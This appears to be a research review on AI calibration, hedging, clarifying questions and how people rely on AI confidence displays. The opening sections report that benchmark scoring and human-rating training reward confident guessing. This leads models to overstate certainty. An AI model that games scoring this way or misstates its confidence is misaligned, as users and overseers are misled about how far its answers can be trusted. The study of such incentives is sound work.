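A calibrated pretrained model still makes errors. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, and a model can't reliably learn one it has seen only once. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the usual tests don't reward that answer.

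Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

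They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance on each of the others. One model says "I don't know" 40 times. The other guesses and gets 10 more right and 30 wrong.

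| Threshold | Penalty per wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for hallucinations does little if every prominent leaderboard still rewards guessing.

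The arithmetic is correct and shows that an incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much any developer's pursuit of benchmark scores has contributed to overconfidence. Training on human ratings may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their standard training gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence had no effect on the reward. On unfamiliar questions, this training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. On familiar questions, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, while the model still claimed certainty almost every time.

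### Training for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number mattered. In their method, called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

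The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, which makes the second term zero. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. When q = p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model would lose nothing by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, whereas a calibrated answer with 60% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated answer with 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

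The results for the model trained on the multi-paragraph questions were:

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
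| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. The second model also worked well on these questions, but it requires training and running two large models. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR cut the calibration error by more than half compared with the standard reward, to 0.21, which is still large. The RLCR-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its confidence in them added up to more than 100%.

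The new reward reduced error more than telling the model to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model with standard training to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and it wrote less than half as much text as it did with the analysis.

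In a second experiment, with maths problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on familiar material and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar material. When the model was first shown 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, these errors fell further, to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on the unfamiliar questions also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. All these results come from one fairly small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

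Other work also finds that training helps but leaves larger errors on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method called CalibSFT. With the model's stated confidence averaged over repeated answers that agreed, CalibSFT reduced the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar material and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar material. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tests a different method, which trains a small Gemma model to state how consistent its answers are. That method failed its pre-registered test, and the researchers had to devise a fix afterwards.

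### Whether hedging words match measured uncertainty

Chatbots more often express doubt with words such as "possibly" than with percentages. To check whether these words match the model's uncertainty, researchers compare how certain each claim sounds with a measure of the model's confidence in it. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims. Suppose the first sounds 100% certain and the second 40% certain, while the model's measured confidence is 100% in the first and 90% in the second. The gaps of 0 and 0.5 average 0.25, so the faithfulness score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

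This calculation requires a number for each word. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from psychological studies of how people use such words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 60–70% and "almost certain" means 90–100%. A reader who hasn't seen the scale may understand the words differently.

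A simple average of faithfulness scores can hide poor hedging. Suppose a model is 100% confident in 90 claims and 20% confident in 10, but states all of them without hedging. Its average score is 0.92. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calculates the average within each band of confidence and then averages the bands. The same model then scores (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60, which reflects its failure to hedge the doubtful claims.

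The evidence suggests that models don't reliably express the uncertainty that other methods can measure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence were geometrically orthogonal, so a change in one need not appear in the other. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* used a separate measure of confidence to adjust a model's hedges after it had answered. This consistently worked better than prompting-based methods, but the hedges could only be as good as that measure.

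A model's wording can perfectly match the consistency of its answers and still mislead the reader. This happens, for example, if the model gives the same wrong date every time and writes "certainly".

### New hospitals and scanners

An image classifier can be well calibrated at one hospital and badly calibrated at the next, even if it ranks patients equally well at both. Suppose it was trained at a clinic where half the patients were ill, and it gives a certain X-ray an 80% chance of showing disease. If that estimate is correct for the clinic, such images are four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. At a screening centre where only 10% of people are ill, the odds of illness for the same image are 1/9 × 4, or 4 to 9. The classifier still gives 80%, but the true probability is about 31%.

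A new slide scanner could also change a model's confidence without any change in the patient. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) studied two AI models on tissue slides from five scanners and found that changing the scanner changed how the models represented the same tissue. Their correction method moved the representations 16% to 39% closer together but did not make them identical. The study didn't measure confidence, but a classifier calculates its confidence from such a representation.

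Researchers measure these effects by testing a classifier on data from places not represented in its training data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), for example, trains a tissue classifier on images from three hospitals and tests it on images from two others that stain their slides differently.

A method that recalibrates a classifier well on familiar data may not work well on data from other sources. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on each of eight models that process medical images and text, first on familiar data and then on data from other sources. For most of the models tested on retinal photographs, the two rankings were unrelated or negatively correlated. A hospital therefore can't safely choose a method from the developer's results alone, and needs local cases with known diagnoses to test the methods on.

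## Tests of AI systems that ask before they act

To test whether an AI asks when it should, researchers need unclear requests, a record of what the user wanted, and a person or program to answer the AI's questions.

### A robot that asks when several actions remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, ran an early test of this kind. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their method, KnowNo, has four steps:

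1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that action. Comparing letters avoids a bias in comparing whole sentences, which tend to be less probable the longer they are.
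3. Conformal prediction removes the options with too little confidence, using a cut-off calculated from 400 earlier scenarios with known answers.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the action, the robot fails only when the right action is missing from the list. So a list that contains the right action 85% of the time gives a success rate of at least 85%. Tasks with several steps need a stricter cut-off, because three independent steps at 85% would all succeed only 61% of the time. To set one, KnowNo scores each past task by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step.

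The table shows results with real robots. The simpler method adds up the model's probabilities until the total passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold to give the same rate of correct plans.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
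| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking questions nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method. But KnowNo still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials, so someone had to be available to answer in almost every trial. In the kitchen, the robot failed at some tasks it had planned correctly, and the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

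The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions either. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whichever options they labelled, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. Unlike the calculation for the booking assistant, a prediction set also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as misplacing a toy doughnut.

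### Training language models to ask

Ordinary training gives chatbots little reason to ask questions, because it rates one response at a time and a question doesn't contain an answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded a model for how the rest of the conversation went. For each possible response, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reward was the average score of these simulated conversations. Each score combined task success with a third model's rating of the conversation's interactivity, minus a penalty for length.

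In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model asked about the user's preferences first. Both responses scored zero for task success at that point, because the first was wrong and the second contained no code. The question scored higher once the reward included the next two turns.

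Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the original model and with the same model told to ask questions:

| | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Tokens per coding conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |

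The reported average improvement in task performance is 18.5% over the best untrained version, but this is a relative figure, and the gains in the table are only two to four percentage points. The conversations also got shorter, probably because a brief question takes less text than a wrong answer and its correction.

CollabLLM also asked more unnecessary questions than the original model. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. If ten questions in every hundred were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about roughly five of those and 25 of the 90 clear ones, so about five in six of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

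In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the original model and reported 17.6% higher satisfaction. Participants rated their own documents, so it's uncertain whether the writing was better. They also had to complete at least eight turns, so it's unclear whether people who were free to stop would have tolerated the questions. One participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

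### Learning by watching

An assistant can also learn what someone wants without asking. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with an assistance game can't send messages. It can move, place or break a block, or wait, and it has to work out the plan of the house from what the player does. Some work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan. If the assistant builds a wall too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant breaks the others.

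Sixteen people tested the new assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which assistant they had. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when working alone. They also rated it well above the imitation-trained assistant, which scored 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness.

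The players could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, so they knew exactly what they wanted and every correction was informative. Someone designing a house as she went along might break a block because she had changed her mind, and the assistant could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Software tasks with details removed

Software is convenient for these tests because researchers can delete details from a request and then run the finished program to see whether it does what the full request specified. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with a standard set of programming tasks. The models struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones, but their performance on incomplete requests improved by up to 74% when they interacted with the user.

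*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Half of the 300 tasks involved querying a database, and the other half involved changing existing code. Each task had three to five gaps. For example, one task was to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, with no definition of "quick". An agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplied a detail only if the question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

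| Agent | Tasks | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | Code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

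(The paper's text gives slightly different best scores, 38% for databases and 12% for code.) Asking recovered less than half of the agents' performance on database tasks and very little on code. GPT-5.4 mostly proceeded without detecting the gaps. Gemini found more of them on database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad or missed the point.

An agent fails a task if it misses a single gap, so the pass rates are lower than the share of gaps the agents found. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, which excludes cases where a sensible guess would have been fine. The results are good evidence that agents miss gaps, but they don't show how often this causes ordinary work to go wrong.

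Many gaps became visible only after work began. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database request and ask questions but not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at the material will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask about.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward that combines the last two columns of the table and is high only when both are high. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

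More recent agents do better when explicitly instructed to clarify the request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent inspected the files and questioned a simulated client, then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and passed 63. The weakest of the nine models passed 39.

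Models that understood the client better also tended to build better software, but this may only be because stronger models are better at both. GPT-6 Astra's lead calls for some caution too, because Li and colleagues used that model to extract the requirements from the original conversations. Since the agents were instructed to ask, the test provides little evidence of whether they would have noticed the need to ask on their own.

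How much an answer helps an agent depends on what information the request left out. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. Their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by about 8 when the context was unclear. When the request left out constraints on how to do the work, agents would complete barely more tasks, and their compliance with the constraints would rise by only 4.5 points. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analysed 700 incomplete software tasks and found that information about the error was more strongly associated with success than implementation details or abstract statements of the goal. The two findings may be compatible, since the goal of a bug report is usually obvious. *Asking What Matters* also found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions.

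Simulated users make these tests cheap and repeatable, but they can make asking look more useful than it is with real people. In the Upwork test, a second model checked every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent saw it. *ClarEval* (2026), another coding test, uses a simulated user that follows fixed rules. A real client may misunderstand the question, contradict herself, tire of being asked or not know what she wants until she sees a first version. But simulated users can also be too strict. A human colleague asked a vague question about pit stops would probably mention the time limit anyway.

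### Which object the person means

A request can seem complete to a person but be ambiguous to an AI because they see different things. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI chooses from 24 pieces that the person can't see, so "the pink spiral piece" may describe two of them.

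In recorded games, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of its placements, but its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When the researchers separately asked it for a probability for every piece, its average confidence in its choice was 55%. The calibration error was 0.15 with this method, compared with 0.44 for the token probabilities. The AUC was about 0.65 with both methods, so even the better-calibrated figures only weakly separated right choices from wrong ones.

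The model's stated probabilities responded much more to vague instructions than to similar-looking pieces. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the probabilities spread from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. Adding pieces that looked like the target raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the spread. The model often moved most of its confidence to one wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

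The models seldom asked which piece the person meant. When given images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5's questions were somewhat well aimed, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the AI in the original game had chosen wrongly and on 11% of those where it had chosen correctly.

Poelitz and colleagues wanted to find out what people would do with better information. They showed 210 participants recorded moves, about 36% of which were correct. Participants saw one of five versions and said whether they would accept each move.

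| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the AI's probabilities were spread out | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

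With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the piece helped a lot, because participants could compare it with the instruction. Expressing doubt only on wrong moves helped further, but a real system couldn't do this unless it could already identify the wrong moves.

The fourth version is the one a developer could build, and it worked poorly. The moves on which it expressed doubt were wrong 69% of the time, only slightly more often than moves overall (64%). When it expressed doubt about a correct move, acceptance fell to 49%, compared with 87% for the same moves with only a description. Participants were judging recordings, so their choices had no effect on the game. In a live game, they could have asked the AI to check the piece and perhaps corrected the mistake.

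### How often a coding agent and its users stop each other

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage records from late 2025 and early 2026 for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to get passwords or access in 12% and to ask for approval in 11%, so many of the stops had little to do with unclear wording. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In some of these cases the agent may have needed to ask first, but the category also includes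 mistakes that no question would have prevented.

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Yet they also more often let it work without approving each action, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who go on to use it for hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start.

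These figures come from one company's product, and a Claude model classified the reasons for stopping because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. Features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often the agent asks. More fundamentally, the logs don't record what each user wanted. If Claude Code guesses wrongly and the user doesn't notice, the session can look the same as if it had guessed correctly. The logs also don't show whether a user who answered a question would have preferred the agent to continue without asking. To measure the effect of asking, a company could randomly vary how readily its agent asks. People who don't know the setting could then check the finished work against what each user wanted.

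## Laboratory experiments: what people do when shown an AI's confidence

Unlike usage logs, laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of showing people an AI's confidence. Volunteers typically answer a series of questions with known answers and see an AI's suggestion for each. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

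### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

Because the experiments used different scores, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is uplift. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), so there was no complementarity on average.

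| Results included | People with AI compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI when each worked alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

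Only 34 results concerned creative tasks, so the apparent gain on them could be chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant. The method may also account for part of the overall shortfall, because luck affects whether the person or the AI scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate the winner's real ability.

The largest difference in the table is between cases where people alone outperformed the AI and cases where the AI outperformed them. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI again got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%. They suggest that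 people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision.

The hotel reviews also show how hard it is to improve on a stronger AI. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 69% of their disagreements. To beat it, participants would have had to pick the right answer in more than 69% of those disagreements. Their overall score, also 69%, implies that they picked correctly in only about 60% of them.

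Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing an explanation made a significant difference to these results, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on both. That conclusion may go too far, because the analysis compared experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An average effect near zero could mean that confidence displays have no effect, or that the benefits of good displays cancel out the harm from bad ones.

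### What later analyses found

The experiments in that analysis mostly predate modern chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall (g = −0.20).

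AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimated gain may be somewhat too high. The shortfall against the better of people alone and AI alone didn't clearly show this pattern.

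Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a different explanation for the poor results. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

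| Condition | Results | People with AI compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanation but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanation and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This pattern is consistent with the idea that people need to see outcomes before they can use information about an AI well. However, none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, which is a problem in breast screening, where missed cancers are often discovered late.

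### Less reliance, better reliance and better decisions

A confidence display can make people follow an AI less often without making them any better at choosing when to follow it. It can also improve that choice without improving their final answers. In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and gets 80 right. A person can accept each answer or replace it with her own. When she rejects a wrong answer, she has a one-in-four chance of knowing the right one.

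| What she sees | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 72 | 16 | 73 |
| A general warning that the AI makes mistakes | 60 | 12 | 62 |
| Confidence that helps separate right from wrong | 72 | 8 | 75 |

The warning reduces the participant's overreliance from 16 cases to 12, but she also rejects 12 more right answers, and her score falls by 11 points. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would call the warning a success. The useful confidence display halves her overreliance without making her reject more right answers, yet she gains only two points because she seldom knows the answer when the AI is wrong. If she had a three in four chance of knowing it, the display would raise her score from 75 to 81, which is higher than the AI's score alone.

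Many experiments don't measure enough to tell these effects apart. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed research on AI advice and found only 22 papers that met their criteria, which included measuring appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance from people's decisions. They warn that trust questionnaires can't replace such measurements, since someone can trust an AI highly because it usually agrees with her, or distrust it and still have to use it. Methods meant to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven papers, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

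### Numbers

People respond to numerical confidence. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. This matches the last row of the example above, where choosing better when to rely on the AI helps little if people don't have better answers to use instead.

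Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with other kinds of support on two tasks. The tasks were Raven's matrices (puzzles in which people pick the picture that completes a pattern) and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each participant answered ten questions. One group did the matrices without AI, and everyone else saw the AI's suggested answer to each question. Some also saw the probability the AI gave each option, and others saw an explanation. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

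| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Pattern puzzles | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
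| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

The score of 57.0% is calculated from the other figures in its row. On the puzzles, people without AI got only 24.6% right, so the AI's answer helped a great deal. People who also saw probabilities scored highest, but with 20 people in each group, the differences between the kinds of support weren't statistically significant. The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, which makes their effects harder to compare. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's wrong answers than those who saw only its choice, but they also rejected more right ones, and their score was slightly lower.

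The AI's probabilities on the puzzles contained more useful information than participants used. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a program would have scored 69.5%, compared with the participants' 60.5%, if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart and used the participant's answer otherwise. But they applied this rule afterwards to the same responses, so it still needs testing on new people and new puzzles.

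How a number is presented may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening. When the display showed uncertainty as a frequency, such as "7 out of 10", people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately and were less influenced by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

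According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. This may limit the harm from overconfident numbers where people soon see whether the AI was right, but it offers little protection in experiments or jobs where they don't.

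### Hedging words

The wording of a hedge affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty worked less well, although it conveyed much the same information.

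Relying less on wrong answers helps only if people still accept most of the right ones. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the AI's own probabilities discouraged people from accepting correct moves more than wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues also cite research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

General disclaimers such as "AI can make mistakes" have a similar weakness. They appear beside every answer, so they can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

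### Marks on words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A reader can't tell from a single percentage which part of a long answer to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed confidence information would help. They asked 192 people, recruited through the research website Prolific, eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one number for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. A fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given lower probabilities. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

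| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Figures for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often. The increase was similar whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, so people's accuracy didn't improve. None of the differences in accuracy between the groups was statistically significant.

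The likely reason is that the shading showed the model's confidence in its wording, not whether its claims were true. Readers may have assumed that unshaded claims were safe to trust, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

People who saw the reasoning diagram checked outside sources less often. They followed a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it. Participants' accuracy didn't suffer, but they relied less on outside evidence and more on information from the same model. If the model is confidently wrong, its diagram may well be wrong too.

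The experiment didn't isolate the effect of more detailed marks, because each version used a different graphic and a different way of estimating uncertainty. The researchers also didn't adjust the model's estimates, even where it was overconfident about a wrong answer, so the results are evidence about marks that a developer could add now, and more accurate marks might work better.

### A range around a forecast

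An AI that forecasts a quantity can show a range instead of a probability. Rollwagen and colleagues tested this with 16 hospital staff: 12 ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts, and four nurses. Their program predicted how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent over the next 30 days. A dark line showed the most likely number, and a lighter band around it showed a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual number 95% of the time. A button opened a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

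Participants were good at using the program but bad at reading the bands. On average, they found 94% of the days on which they needed to change the shift plan, helped by a display that highlighted them. They found only 41% of the days when the forecast of care demand was most certain, and 44% of the days when the forecast of absences was least certain. When they could also see how earlier forecasts had turned out, their score for absences rose to 75%. Their score for care demand fell to 28%, though that drop could be due to chance. Everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

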